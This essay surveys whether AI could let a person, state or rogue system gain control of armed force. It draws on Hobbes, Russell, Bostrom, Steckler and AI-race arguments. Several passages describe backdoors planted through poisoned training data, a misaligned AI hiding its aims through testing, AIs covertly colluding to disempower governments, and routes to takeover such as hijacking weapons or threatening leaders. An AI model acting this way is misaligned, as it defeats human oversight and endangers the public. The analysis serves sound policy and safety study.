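The intruder might also create the flaw. Models learn from enormous amounts of public text, and an attacker can add to it. Banerjee and Aarne cite an experiment in which 250 malicious documents planted a backdoor in models with up to 13 billion weights. They also cite a security researcher who placed text in public code collections in 2025. The Chinese model DeepSeek R1 learned from those collections, and the text let users get round its safety rules. Getting round a chatbot's rules is much easier than taking control of a weapon, but the researcher was acting alone.

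Buying weapons from several suppliers may not solve the problem if all their programmers use the same AI coding tool. Banerjee and Aarne describe a hypothetical case, set in 2028, in which Chinese intelligence officers corrupt a popular American coding model. The model leaves subtle security holes in the software of banks, defence contractors and government agencies, which the officers exploit. The developer discovers the tampering after nine months, by which time nobody can tell the safe code from the rest. Two weapons could share a flaw in this way even if neither had an AI model on board.

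To gain a decisive share of force, an intruder would need a flaw in most of the weapons that mattered and a way to reach them. The intruder would also have to direct the weapons, not just break them, and keep control until the owners could no longer cut them off. These conditions would be hard to meet, because military networks are often separate from the internet, and drones without antennas, like those that struck Zaporizhzhia, can't take orders from anyone after launch.

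A foreign state would have an easier task than a hacker because it already has an army. If it disabled most of its opponent's machines, its own forces could decide the war without taking control of any drones. The greater danger from shared flaws therefore seems to be that a country would lose a war, rather than that a hacker would become its ruler.

### An AI system acting for itself

A misaligned AI system might seek control of weapons because they would help it achieve almost any aim and prevent people from switching it off. Nobody would have to intend this. Cotra thinks the way companies train AI systems could easily give the systems incentives to undermine human control.

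Such a system could start out inside an AI company rather than in the armed forces. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) point out in *AI Behind Closed Doors* that the most advanced systems will first operate inside the companies that develop them, where outsiders know little about their use. A company might unknowingly assign its AI research to a system that was covertly pursuing its own aims. The system could then gather resources and access undetected. It might also shape later models, including those the company sold to armies.

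The system would have to hide its aims through years of testing, and its copies and successors would have to share those aims or at least cooperate. It would also have to control enough weapons to defeat the forces still under human command. People still did most of the refueling, rearming and repair in 2026, so to keep its weapons working afterward, the system would need robots to replace them or a way to deceive or threaten them into continuing.

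Cotra doubts that rivalry between countries would be a safeguard. China's machines could resist an American force that had escaped its government's control, and vice versa, but developers are likely to train their systems in broadly similar ways, so both countries' systems could be badly misaligned at the same time. Even if the systems had different aims, they might cooperate to disempower both governments. They do so in *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in 2025, because each system would get little of what it wanted while people remained in charge and would therefore gain from an agreement to share power.

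Reaching that agreement could be difficult. The two systems would need a way to communicate without either government noticing, and each would have to trust the other not to expose the plot or take everything afterwards. Either government could also reward its system for reporting an approach from the other side. Systems far more capable than people might overcome these obstacles, but no one can tell from a scenario how likely that is. Cotra's point still weakens the case for relying on rivalry, because two armies protect people from each other's machines only if both sets of machines are unlikely to go wrong together.

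### A false report about a Chinese ship

An AI system could also influence a force without controlling any weapons, if officers acted on what it told them. Something like this happened in the spring of 2026, although the system seems simply to have made a mistake. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026), published by CNN, revealed that an intelligence report had circulated in the US military during the war with Iran, warning that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme.

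*AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026) reports that an analyst at Special Operations Command asked an AI chatbot about intelligence related to a Chinese ship's manifest. The chatbot, which reportedly combined public information with classified intercepts, misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the answer into a standard intelligence report, and the familiar format apparently made it look like any other. The military prepared to intercept the ship, and aircraft were already in the air and armed personnel were getting ready to board when officials looked more closely at the underlying intelligence, found the error and called off the operation.

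One of CNN's sources said the report was "entirely false" and "almost started a war". The account relies on four anonymous sources, and CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying. US Central Command did not immediately respond to a request for comment, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026).

People made every decision in this story, and nothing in it suggests a hidden loyalty, an intruder or a misaligned system. Human analysts have also sent forces after the wrong target. But aircraft took off before anyone had properly checked a machine-generated claim. Officials found the mistake because they could still go back to the intelligence behind the report. If AI systems had also collected and sorted that intelligence, and one of them had been trying to deceive, the officials might have found nothing wrong.

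### Whether a human takeover would be worse

If machines stopped obeying the government, it might not be obvious at first whether a person or an AI system had caused it, and the difference would matter for prevention. A human plotter has a motive, needs access and may leave behind messages or tampered data. If the cause is a misaligned system, investigators may have neither tampered data to find nor a suspect to name, the two things that helped in Lamerton and Roger's experiment.

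People disagree about whether a human or an AI takeover would be worse. In Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* (2025), a rough research note, Tom Davidson, who co-wrote the coup report, leans towards thinking a human takeover would be worse. He argues that evolution often rewarded people for selfishness and cruelty, whereas developers mostly try to reward AI systems for being honest and kind, and can monitor them much more closely. He therefore expects the average AI system to meet human moral standards better than the average person does.

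Davidson recognises that the relevant comparison is between the people and the AI systems that would actually seize power. This could reverse the result, because AI systems' values are much harder to predict. Suppose values are scored on a scale, with higher scores being better, and the scores follow bell curves. People average 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and AI systems average 1 with a standard deviation of 3. If only those scoring below −2 seize power, the people who do so will average about −2.4 and the AI systems about −3.6. The AI systems that seize power would then be worse than the people who do, even though AI systems are better on average.

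Davidson answers first that whether someone seizes power depends more on their respect for law and cooperation than on how good their long-term goals are. An AI takeover would therefore show mainly that developers had failed to make the system accept human control, and the system might still have fairly good values. Davidson's second answer is that the people most likely to seize power are unusually callous and self-obsessed. They may also want revenge or enjoy cruelty, which seems less likely in a machine.

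Davidson also gives a reason to doubt his own conclusion. Future systems may get most of their training from automated tasks that reward success rather than kindness, and the mix will probably vary by industry. A system that looks after patients might get plenty of training in kindness, but one that directs drones presumably would not. His argument is therefore weaker for military AI than for the chatbots he partly bases it on.

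Readers on the online forum LessWrong raised other objections to *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover*. One argued that training often produces goals quite different from those the developers wanted, and that an AI takeover is much more likely than a human one to end in human extinction. Even a brutal dictator usually wants something from other people, if only their fear, and people who survive have some chance of recovering. Another reader answered that past conquerors spared people partly because they needed their cooperation. A ruler who could replace everyone with machines would not need it, so history may be a poor guide to how that ruler would behave.

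A human takeover could also lead to an AI takeover. Anyone who seized power with AI would have to put it in charge of weapons and remove the people who could stop it, which would make it easier for the AI to take over if it turned out to be misaligned.

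## The view that a single controller of force would protect humanity

In *Leviathan* (1651), the philosopher Thomas Hobbes argued that people are in far more danger when several groups hold armed force than when one ruler holds all of it. He was writing just after the English civil wars, in which the king and Parliament had raised armies against each other. People who would welcome a single controller of force today mostly rely on some version of his argument, with countries or AI developers in place of the warring factions.

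### Hobbes and Locke on who commands the army

Hobbes first claims, in chapter 13, that people are roughly equal in their power to kill. Even the weakest can kill the strongest by plotting in secret or joining with others, so nobody is strong enough to be safe. Where no power can "overawe them all", Hobbes says, people quarrel because they compete for goods, distrust each other (he calls this "diffidence") and care about their reputations. Distrust is the most troubling cause because it can make even peaceful people fight. Two neighbours who only want to be left alone may each think that the other might attack and that striking first would be safer.

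Promises don't solve this problem, because nobody can rely on a promise that nobody enforces. Small alliances don't solve it either, because a slightly larger alliance can defeat them. In chapter 17 Hobbes concludes that everyone must submit to a sovereign, a person or assembly with enough force to ensure that people lose more than they gain by breaking the peace. People can set up a sovereign by agreement, or a conqueror can become sovereign by sparing their lives in return for obedience. Hobbes gives both kinds of sovereign the same rights.

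Of those rights, the most important here is command of the armed forces, which Hobbes calls the militia. In chapter 18 he argues that if a ruler gives it away, keeping control of the courts is useless, because nobody will carry out their judgments. A ruler who keeps the army but gives up the power to raise money can't pay the soldiers. Hobbes also holds that whoever commands the militia is the sovereign, whatever the constitution says.

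Hobbes knew that this left subjects at the ruler's mercy. He answered that every form of government has drawbacks, and that the worst of them hardly compare with the miseries of civil war. He also thought rulers had little to gain from harming their subjects, whose strength was the source of their own. That last argument would be much weaker if the ruler's soldiers and workers were machines. In *Behemoth*, his history of the civil wars, Hobbes asked "what shall force the army?", recognising that his sovereign needed people's obedience.

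In section 137 of his *Second Treatise of Government* (1689), John Locke argued that people who submit to an absolute ruler disarm themselves and arm him against them. He thought a person was much worse off under the arbitrary power of one man who commands 100,000 than under the arbitrary power of 100,000 separate men. Separate men want different things, and a victim can resist or escape them one at a time, but the commander's men all act on his will.

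Hobbes could fairly reply that Locke's 100,000 men would not stay separate for long. They would form factions, which he feared more than lone attackers. But Locke wanted a government, not anarchy. It would be bound by settled, published laws, made by one group of people and carried out by another. To refute Locke, Hobbes therefore has to show that divided control of the army sooner or later leads to war.

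Dividing control of the army doesn't generally produce the collapse that Hobbes predicted. Many countries have let one institution command the army and another pay for it, and have gone for generations without a civil war. This arrangement owes much to English and American disputes over standing armies. It doesn't guarantee peace, since the United States fought a civil war in the 1860s. Hobbes's argument is stronger between countries, because they have no common laws that anyone can enforce against the most powerful of them.

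### Russell's world authority

Hobbes did not propose a world sovereign. He thought kings faced each other like gladiators, with weapons drawn, but their subjects could still work and trade behind the frontiers. The British philosopher Bertrand Russell thought modern war had ended that safety. *Russell's leviathan* (Lippincott, 1990) traces how Russell extended Hobbes's reasoning from individuals to states over some thirty years. By 1945 Russell held that all of Hobbes's valid arguments for government also applied to international government.

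In *The Atomic Bomb and the Prevention of War* (1946), Russell argued that only an international government with a monopoly of serious weapons could permanently prevent great wars. It would own the only atomic bombs, the only plants that could make them, and the only air force and battleships. To stop one nation from capturing this force, he wanted its scientists, squadrons and crews to mix nationalities so thoroughly that no unit larger than a company could develop national feeling. This was a real check on the world authority, but only while people operated the weapons. If machines replaced them, mixing nationalities would achieve nothing, and the authority would need some other protection against capture. According to BRACERS, a catalogue of Russell's letters, five American periodicals refused the essay before the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* printed it in full.

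Russell did not expect countries to give up their weapons just because it was in their interest. He thought a world government would most likely grow out of the dominance of one nation. He argued that the United States should use its nuclear monopoly while it lasted, by leading an alliance that would invite the Soviet Union to join and threaten war if it refused.

How warlike Russell's position was depends on what he expected the Soviet Union to do. In *Bertrand Russell and Preventive War*, Perkins (1994) distinguishes calling for war from threatening it in the expectation that the threat will be enough. He finds that Russell's public position from 1945 to 1947 was the second. But in a private letter of May 1948, Russell still supported the threat even though he no longer thought the Soviets would yield without war. Lippincott reports that Russell was prepared to contemplate about 500 million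 deaths, roughly a fifth of the people then alive.

Such a calculation makes sense only if the alternative is even worse, and Russell thought it was. He expected a world of rival nuclear powers to destroy itself sooner or later. No nuclear war had followed by late 2026, 77 years after the first Soviet test ended the American monopoly. This counts against the more alarming estimates of the danger, but Russell may still be right about the next few centuries even if he was wrong about the first few decades. If the risk of nuclear war were 1 percent a year, there would be about a 46 percent chance of getting through 77 years without one, and less than a 1 percent chance of getting through 500.

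Albert Einstein saw the same danger as Russell and shared his aim of a world government, but rejected the threat of war. In *Did Russell Advocate Preventive Atomic War Against the USSR?*, Blitz compares their policies. Einstein wanted to invite the Soviet Union to join and, if it declined, to start without it and keep trying to bring it in. His plan avoided the immediate risk of war, but the world government would have had no monopoly of force for as long as the Soviets stayed out.

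### Whether a world ruler would loosen its grip

Russell admitted that a world government might be oppressive, but he argued in 1950 that national governments had also been oppressive when they were new, and that hardly anyone thought this a good reason for anarchy within a nation. He wrote that any world government, "whether good, bad or indifferent", would at least let the human species continue. He also expected any oppression to pass. In his book *Power* (1938) he had argued that despots stay in power mainly because people fear foreign enemies, so people freed from the fear of war would in time find ways to restrain their rulers.

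The lack of foreign enemies could just as easily have the opposite effect. *Extreme power concentration*, an article by 80,000 Hours, which advises people on careers tackling global problems, points out that no outside power could bring down a regime that ruled the whole world. The article also includes an argument that gives Russell some support, though it doesn't present the argument as compelling. Rulers who were certain to stay in power would no longer need censorship or torture to protect themselves, but they might still use both out of spite or fanaticism.

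Immanuel Kant had rejected the idea of a universal ruler more than a century before Russell wrote about it. In *Perpetual Peace* (1795), he argued that separate states, even if always at risk of war, were better than a single power that had absorbed the rest. He thought that laws lose their force as a government spreads over more territory, and that the result is a soulless despotism that finally collapses into anarchy. He preferred a federation of free states that would keep the peace among themselves without a common ruler.

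Kant and Russell therefore disagreed about how a world ruler's power would change over time. Kant expected it to decay into disorder, and Russell expected it to soften into something like ordinary government. Both forecasts depend on the ruler's reliance on people. Distant officials can ignore instructions, and subjects can become bored with an official creed or withdraw their loyalty. Software that read every official's messages, and weapons that always obeyed, would weaken both mechanisms, making Kant's collapse and Russell's gradual improvement less likely. The despotism that both men treated as temporary might then continue.

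### Bostrom's argument from coordination

In *What is a singleton?*, Nick Bostrom (2006) accepts that a singleton could be good, bad or neutral. He argues that a good one could solve coordination problems that might be impossible to solve in a world with many independent powers. In an arms race, for example, two states may each spend a fortune on weapons only because the other does. Both would be better off if both stopped, but neither can safely stop alone. An agency above them could make both stop. Bostrom's case does not rely on conquest, or on a despot who becomes milder over time.

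80,000 Hours lists three ways a single controller might reduce the dangers of AI. A sole developer would face no competitive pressure to skimp on safety. If one country had all the power, it would have no other great power to fight. And if only one group had access to the most dangerous capabilities, fewer people could misuse them, for instance to make biological weapons. But regulation, treaties and better safety research might reduce the same dangers without a single controller. All three benefits also arrive only once power is fully concentrated. Until then, the prospect of becoming the controller, or of living under someone else's control, gives everyone more reason to take risks.

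Bostrom added another reason in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been beneficial or mixed, but someone may draw a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that discovers it. He asks what would have happened if nuclear explosions had been easy to make with materials that anyone could buy. If one person in a million would use such a device, a world of eight billion people would have 8,000 attackers, and a police force that stopped 99.9 percent of them would still let eight through.

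In another of his examples, a new weapon gives such an advantage to whoever strikes first that two governments are tempted to attack, although neither wants a war. Bostrom concludes that at some level of technology devastation becomes extremely likely unless the world acquires two abilities it now lacks: policing that could stop almost any individual from doing something catastrophic, and global governance that could stop any state from doing so. He sketches a system in which everyone wears a device with cameras and microphones, and recognises that it could help a tyrant. He argues that nobody has a plan for what to do if a black ball turns up, though he does not claim that one exists.

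In *Bounding Power* (2007), the political scientist Daniel Deudney agrees with Hobbes and Russell that anarchy becomes less tolerable as weapons become more destructive, but he rejects rule from the top as the solution. He thinks both are dangerous because neither reliably restrains the people with the weapons. He calls his alternative "negarchy", an order in which armed parties restrain one another so that none can attack or dominate the rest. His main historical example is the United States before its Civil War, when the states had their own militias and the federal government had only a small army. He favours the same approach to nuclear weapons, with states restraining each other's arsenals through arms control.

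A treaty between governments would work only if the parties could detect and stop a violation before it was too late. That is plausible for missiles and large factories, which inspectors can count. It is much less plausible for the home-made bomb Bostrom imagines, because a treaty would not stop someone from building one in a basement unless each government also watched its own citizens very closely. Even then, the world's police forces would not have to answer to one commander, since each country could police its own people while foreign inspectors checked that it was doing so.

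Bostrom's examples therefore support very thorough enforcement more strongly than they support single control. His definition of a singleton also allows for a democratic world government with strong internal checks, which might be close to what Deudney wants. A powerful state that refuses to comply is a harder case, because overruling it by force requires more force than it has, and somebody has to command that force.

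### The argument for a democratic lead in AI

Some writers on AI would give sole control of military force to a democracy or an alliance of democracies. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) calls the belief behind this the "dominance doctrine". Its supporters expect automated AI research to make even a small lead insurmountable. They think the leading side could then develop new weapons, including cyberattacks or missile defences that made a rival's nuclear forces useless, and disarm its opponents with little harm to itself.

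Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known version of the argument in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He thought a lead of only months could be decisive, and that whoever had superintelligence would completely dominate those who didn't. He wanted the United States and its allies to get there before China. Once it was clear that they would win, he argued, they should offer China and other adversaries a share of the technology's peaceful benefits and a promise that nobody would interfere in their affairs, in return for accepting rules against its spread.

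Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, similarly hoped in 2024 for an "eternal 1991", a lasting version of the advantage democracies had when the Soviet Union collapsed. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (2025) he wrote that American and other democratic companies needed better models than China's, and that a temporary lead might become a durable one. The idea also had support in Washington, where a commission that advises Congress on China recommended in November 2024 a programme like the Manhattan Project to develop artificial general intelligence.

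Hobbes cared much less about who ruled than about whether anyone did. Aschenbrenner's argument depends on the winner being a democracy, because voters and courts are supposed to keep it from abusing its advantage. But nobody outside the winning country could make it keep the deal he proposes, and a later government might not want to.

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, accept for the sake of argument that superintelligence would give the first country to build it a decisive military advantage. They argue that the few people who controlled the system would then have a decisive advantage over their fellow citizens too. This would make a successful coup far more likely, so a race meant to protect liberal democracy could destroy it in the winning country.

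They also think the country might not survive the race. A rival that saw it was losing would have reason to attack the leader's data centres and chip factories before the work was finished. Rivals that didn't understand what was at stake might not attack, but they wouldn't be racing either. Keeping the project secret would be very hard at the necessary scale. Rivals might also hold off because they thought they could still win, but then the race would be close and nobody would have time to spare for safety. The leader could also lose control of the system. Gradual improvement would let rivals keep up or intervene, so a decisive advantage probably requires a sudden leap, which would leave engineers the least time to work out how to control the system.

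The domestic part of the argument applies to some weapons more than others. Some weapons that would defeat a foreign power, such as a missile shield, would be little use in a coup. A system that could plan, hack and direct robots could threaten people at home as well as abroad. But a few people could not use it to control the country if several institutions had to approve its use, or if it refused illegal orders. Katzke and Futerman agree that it would need principles that override its operators' instructions, but they doubt that a rushed and secret project would produce them. Whether democracy would survive a democratic country's victory therefore depends on whether the country can build these safeguards as quickly as the weapon.

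Supporters of the race can answer that a risky victory is still better than a Chinese one, but this argument works only if someone is bound to win. Katzke and Futerman believe the United States and China could both hold back, because each would prefer mutual restraint to a race and would race only out of fear that the other was racing. In the simple game they use to illustrate this, each side gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0.

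Suppose one side thinks there is a probability *p* that the other will hold back. Holding back is then worth 10*p* on average, and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*. Holding back is better whenever *p* is more than one in nine, so very little trust is needed. This threshold changes a great deal with different payoffs. The first row of the table uses Katzke and Futerman's values, and the other two are invented variations that keep mutual restraint at 10 and a mutual race at 1.

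| Value of racing alone | Value of holding back alone | Confidence in the rival needed to hold back |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 11% |
| 9 | 0 | 50% |
| 2 | −20 | 72% |

In the second row, a government expects to win safely and keep its constitution, so it values racing alone almost as much as peace. If it valued victory at more than 10, it would race even if it were certain that its rival would not. In the third row, the government regards domination by its rival as far worse than a race. Katzke and Futerman themselves describe a government that sees a 10 percent chance of losing control of its own superintelligence and a 20 percent chance that China will build one if the government does not. If it thinks Chinese domination would be as bad as human extinction, it will build its own.

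So Katzke and Futerman's case for restraint depends on governments believing that victory would be dangerous for the winner and having good evidence of what their rivals are doing. They are hopeful about the evidence because the largest data centres are hard to hide from satellites, but they concede that this could change if developers learned to train superintelligence on scattered computers or with much less computing power. Governments would then need to trust each other far more, while inspectors could give them less reason to do so.

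## The view that no single system could gain control of armed force

Both the hopes and the fears about a single controller of armed force assume that someone could gain that control. Steckler (2026), in *A Skeptical Take on AI Takeover Scenarios*, argues that an AI system probably could not. Jake Steckler once commanded a US Army company equipped with attack helicopters and drones, and now works at GovAI, which studies AI governance. He responds to Cotra and others who fear that rogue AI agents could take over an AI company and then the armed forces that depend on it. He doesn't dismiss the early part of that scenario, since AI agents have already escaped from test environments and hacked companies. But he thinks these writers greatly underestimate how hard it would be to go from that to defeating an army.

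### Three ways to gain hard power

In Steckler's account, an AI system could seize power only if it wanted to, was physically able to defeat or deter armed forces, and found people careless enough to give it the chance. It could do so by taking over existing weapons, building its own, persuading or frightening the armed forces into standing down, or combining these methods.

Most takeover stories rely on existing weapons, usually drones that the military has already handed over to AI. Steckler replies that the United States has more than two million troops and about 750 bases abroad, in some 80 countries and territories. Their equipment includes hundreds of warships, thousands of combat aircraft, tanks and heavy guns, even more vehicles of other kinds, and millions of small arms. The military generally keeps this equipment under guard and off the internet, and people operate it. Steckler's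 own company, one of hundreds, had about $400 million worth of equipment. He says a swarm of AI agents could have disabled virtually none of it, even with complete control of the internet and the power grid. Even the drones now in service need someone to switch them on or load them onto a catapult.

Jamming could also cut a central AI off from its weapons. Daniels (2026), in *AI and autonomy in contested operations*, advises US forces to assume that communications will be poor or nonexistent in most future operations.

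To build its own arsenal, an AI system would need automated factories or people willing to make weapons for it. In *Why AI Won't Kill Us by 2030, and Probably Ever* (2026), the physicist Shahin Kaveh objects that writers on AI risk treat the world like a chessboard, on which the cleverer player always wins. He points out that moving enough material around the world to build a machine civilisation takes a long time however clever the planner is, and that someone would probably notice. This is a good objection to a secret build-up, but it is weaker if governments pay for the factories themselves because they believe the AI is on their side, as they do in *AI 2027*, the scenario Kaveh criticises.

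Getting the armed forces to stand down would require the least hardware. Steckler imagines an AI system that threatens, extorts or cajoles leaders into giving the order, or that controls something so dangerous, such as the US nuclear arsenal, that nobody dares to fight back. Subordinates would still have to comply, and they might not if they suspected a machine was behind the order. But guarded bases and old equipment offer little protection against this kind of attack, because it targets a few people's judgement. The false report about a Chinese ship in 2026 showed that officers will sometimes act on a machine's claim before anyone has checked it.

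Steckler accepts that each obstacle could be overcome on its own, but he argues that the worst scenarios are improbable by default because they require many unlikely events to happen together. He adds that the physical obstacles would take years to overcome, and that people would become more alert to the danger in the meantime.

### Why armed forces change slowly

Steckler's examples suggest that the US military rarely changes suddenly, whereas in many takeover stories competition between countries suddenly makes it dependent on AI. Some US cavalry units still rode horses in the 1940s, decades after machine guns and motor vehicles had made horse cavalry obsolete. The Defense Department used eight-inch floppy disks, a 1970s technology, in its nuclear command system until 2019. The Air Force recommended replacing the A-10 attack aircraft in 1986 and was still flying it nearly 40 years later.

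Steckler had explained the slowness in more detail two months earlier in a study for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler, 2026) describes eight barriers to adopting autonomous drones: immature technology, military culture, bureaucracy, politics, weak industry, testing, the difficulty of fitting new machines into existing units, and the time people take to approve the use of force.

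The Replicator programme had several of these problems at once. In 2023 the Pentagon promised to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems within two years. By August 2025 it had delivered hundreds, mostly of one drone model that cost about $100,000 and had struggled in Ukraine. Most expendable drones there cost less than $1,000. Officials told Steckler that the armed services had insisted on using their existing contracts, and that a committee of uniformed officers had picked the drones. American factories also could not make enough drones, partly because the law bars Chinese components from US weapons and China makes most of the cheap components.

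Armed forces may leave new equipment unused even when it arrives on time. From 2014 the US Army paired Apache helicopters with Shadow drones, but the drones took too long to launch and could not fly in wind or rain that the helicopters handled easily. Units began leaving the drones at home when they deployed, but the Army kept the programme until 2025. In 2024, during fighting with Yemen's Houthis, the captain of a US warship who was unsure about using an AI-based software update in combat put off installing it.

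The study isn't independent support for Steckler's argument about takeover, since he wrote both. Ruzic (2026) reaches a similar conclusion in *Constraint Breeds Lethality*, published in the US Army War College's journal, arguing that America lags in adapting to military AI for institutional rather than technological reasons. But Ruzic also argues that scarcity has pushed America's adversaries towards choices that make their weapons deadlier. If so, American slowness may be weak evidence of how quickly an automated force could appear elsewhere.

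### AI as a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued more generally that change from AI will be slow in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. Their term "normal" includes technologies as important as electricity and the internet. They separate the invention of new AI methods, the development of useful products from those methods, and the adoption of the products by people and organisations. Each happens at its own speed, so a laboratory breakthrough can take decades to transform the economy. They expect people and organisations to remain in control throughout, and more and more human work to consist of supervising AI.

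Sceptics can't simply apply this argument to armies, because Narayanan and Kapoor make an exception for military AI, which they think has "unique dynamics". Scott Sullivan, a law professor at the US Military Academy, explains what these might be in *Military AI as 'Abnormal' Technology* (2026). He argues that the things that slow businesses down in adopting AI are weak in armed forces, or even speed adoption up. A hospital that adopts a bad AI tool can expect lawsuits, but taxpayers pay for a failed weapon, and a successful one may harm civilians on the battlefield. Secrecy hides many mistakes, and rivalry rewards whoever moves first. In its AI strategy, the Pentagon tells officials to treat moving too slowly as a greater danger than "imperfect alignment", and calls for a review of funding for exercises that don't make meaningful use of AI.

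Sullivan and Steckler are probably both right about different parts of the department. Orders to hurry have worked well for software. The Pentagon launched GenAI.mil, its platform for generative AI, 54 days after the order to build it, and the platform had 1.7 million active users within about half a year, according to *GenAI.mil and Three Implications for National Security’s AI Era* (2026) from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington. Replicator had more than a year and a half longer but produced only hundreds of drones. So commanders may come to depend on AI for information and plans well before machines replace the people who carry out the plans.

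In July 2026, Narayanan stated the limits of the argument more clearly. He told a machine-learning conference, in *What will be left for us to work on?* (Narayanan, 2026), that the framework was correct "unless and until" some discontinuity made AI's future effects very different from its past ones. His example was recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. He took the possibility seriously but was not very worried about it, because he thought no laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work.

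Others thought the discontinuity was close. By November, Croxton (2026) was reporting in *‘I was seriously wrong’* that experts thought superintelligent AI might arrive as soon as 2027, with AI already speeding up research. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* denies that advanced AI will spread slowly once it exists and that AI progress has strict speed limits. The disagreement matters because many of Steckler's barriers are tasks that people do slowly, such as writing doctrine, testing software and redesigning supply chains. Superhuman systems might do much of this work quickly, but they would still have to wait for mines and factories, and for officers to trust them.

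### Whether new weapons replace soldiers

Another argument, drawn from history, is that weapons change what soldiers do without replacing them. The Internet Governance Project observes in a post that a Roman legionary carried about 45 kilograms of equipment, and that an American soldier in full combat gear carries about the same. As each item became lighter, armies gave the soldier more to do. When tanks replaced horses, cavalrymen got new and more varied jobs inside the tanks.

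The weight of a pack is poor evidence for this, since it mostly reflects how much a person can carry. The tank is a better example, but in many Soviet designs an automatic loader replaced the fourth crew member. More importantly, the argument could be correct and still offer little reassurance, because a technology can greatly reduce the number of soldiers a ruler has to persuade while giving each remaining soldier more to do. A pilot who directs drones has a more varied job, but the pilots replaced by those drones can no longer refuse an order.

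### When obstacles fall together

Steckler gives no probabilities, but a reader following his reasoning might estimate one for each obstacle and multiply them, which can be badly misleading. Suppose five obstacles stand between an AI system and a decisive share of force, and each has a 20 percent chance of being overcome in the next few decades. If the obstacles are independent, the chance that all five are overcome is 0.2⁵, or about one in 3,000.

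Now suppose there is a 20 percent chance of a major war in that time. If war comes, each obstacle has an 80 percent chance of falling, and if it doesn't, each has a 5 percent chance. Each obstacle still has a 20 percent chance of falling overall, because 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.2. But the chance that all five fall is 0.2 × 0.8⁵ + 0.8 × 0.05⁵, which is about 6.6 percent, or one in 15. Multiplying the five separate probabilities gave an answer about 200 times too low.

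| Number of obstacles | Chance that all fall if independent | Chance that all fall if war weakens them together |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 4% | 13% |
| 5 | 0.03% | 6.6% |
| 8 | 0.0003% | 3.4% |

A long list of obstacles is much less reassuring if one event could remove most of them. Steckler's Carnegie study concludes that a total war with an equal adversary would reduce most of the eight barriers: Congress would pass budgets quickly, officers would drop their attachment to familiar weapons, and testers would accept more risk.

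The study also says that some barriers would survive, because a country can't produce batteries or rare earth minerals it hasn't learned to make, however urgent the need. This strengthens the sceptics' case considerably. If one of the five obstacles in the example has a 20 percent chance of falling whether or not there is a war, the chance that all five fall drops from 6.6 percent to 1.6 percent. Links between obstacles can also help the sceptics. If a rapid handover of weapons to machines frightened voters into demanding a halt, overcoming one obstacle would strengthen another, and multiplying the separate probabilities would overstate the chance of a takeover.

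Multiplying probabilities is also valid only for obstacles along the same route. An AI system that failed to take over an arsenal might still persuade a government to stand down, so extra routes raise the overall chance of success. Three independent routes with a 5 percent chance each would give a 14 percent chance that at least one succeeds.

All these inputs are invented, and nobody has a record of past AI takeovers from which to estimate real ones. In *We're all going to die?*, the political scientist Seva Gunitsky (2026) makes this point about estimates of AI catastrophe in general, saying that such percentages express how confident someone feels and shouldn't be mistaken for lottery odds. The example can show that Steckler's obstacles don't simply multiply, but not how probable a takeover is.

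### How war and research could speed things up

Both sides can find some evidence in recent wars about how quickly the barriers fall. Ukraine took one to two years to test and approve an uncrewed system before the war, and now takes as little as two weeks. A small American company won a $30 million contract for an attack drone in the summer of 2025, and US forces were using it in combat less than a year later. Kane and Chaudhry (2026) write in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* that US commanders used Claude, through the Maven system, to generate and prioritise about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the campaign against Iran. Paul Scharre, who led the team that wrote the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, told the podcast host Luisa Rodriguez that armed forces may not want to take people out of the loop but that competition in war will push them to do it.

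So far, though, armies have added drones much faster than they have replaced the people who fly them. Ukraine has been fighting for survival since 2022 and has strong reason to automate, yet it trained more than 50,000 drone pilots in 2025. This is probably the best evidence the sceptics have. Its weakness is that Ukraine needs pilots largely because software still flies and chooses targets worse than people do, and software is improving. The drones that struck Zaporizhzhia in July 2026 seem to have flown their final approach without a pilot, although people had to launch them.

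AI might also make the old equipment irrelevant. Aschenbrenner and *AI 2027* both describe AI that develops weapons or cyberattacks so effective that existing forces could not resist them. Perry World House's *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology* calls the fears in *AI 2027* a "speculative smorgasbord", and nobody has shown that such weapons are possible. But if they are, Steckler's examples of slow replacement are much weaker evidence that no single system could gain control. An army that modernises slowly, as the US cavalry did when it held on to its horses, is hard to hijack but easier for a faster opponent to defeat. Steckler warns in the Carnegie study that China may adopt AI faster than the United States and that a war might leave no time to catch up.

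New designs would still have to be built in factories, where Kaveh's objection applies again. The objection applies less to cyberattacks, which need no new hardware, but cyberattacks could not disable most of the equipment in Steckler's old company. The research argument is therefore more convincing for a large state that can build the new weapons openly and in quantity than for an AI system that has to hide.

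### Rogue systems and heads of government

Steckler is writing about rogue AI, and many of the obstacles he describes disappear if the person seeking control is a president or prime minister. Locked armouries and computers without internet connections keep out an intruder, but the guards will open the doors for their own commander-in-chief. A head of government doesn't have to build factories in secret, because the state can order weapons and pay for them. A head of government is also a legitimate authority, and so doesn't have to trick anyone into thinking that an order comes from one.

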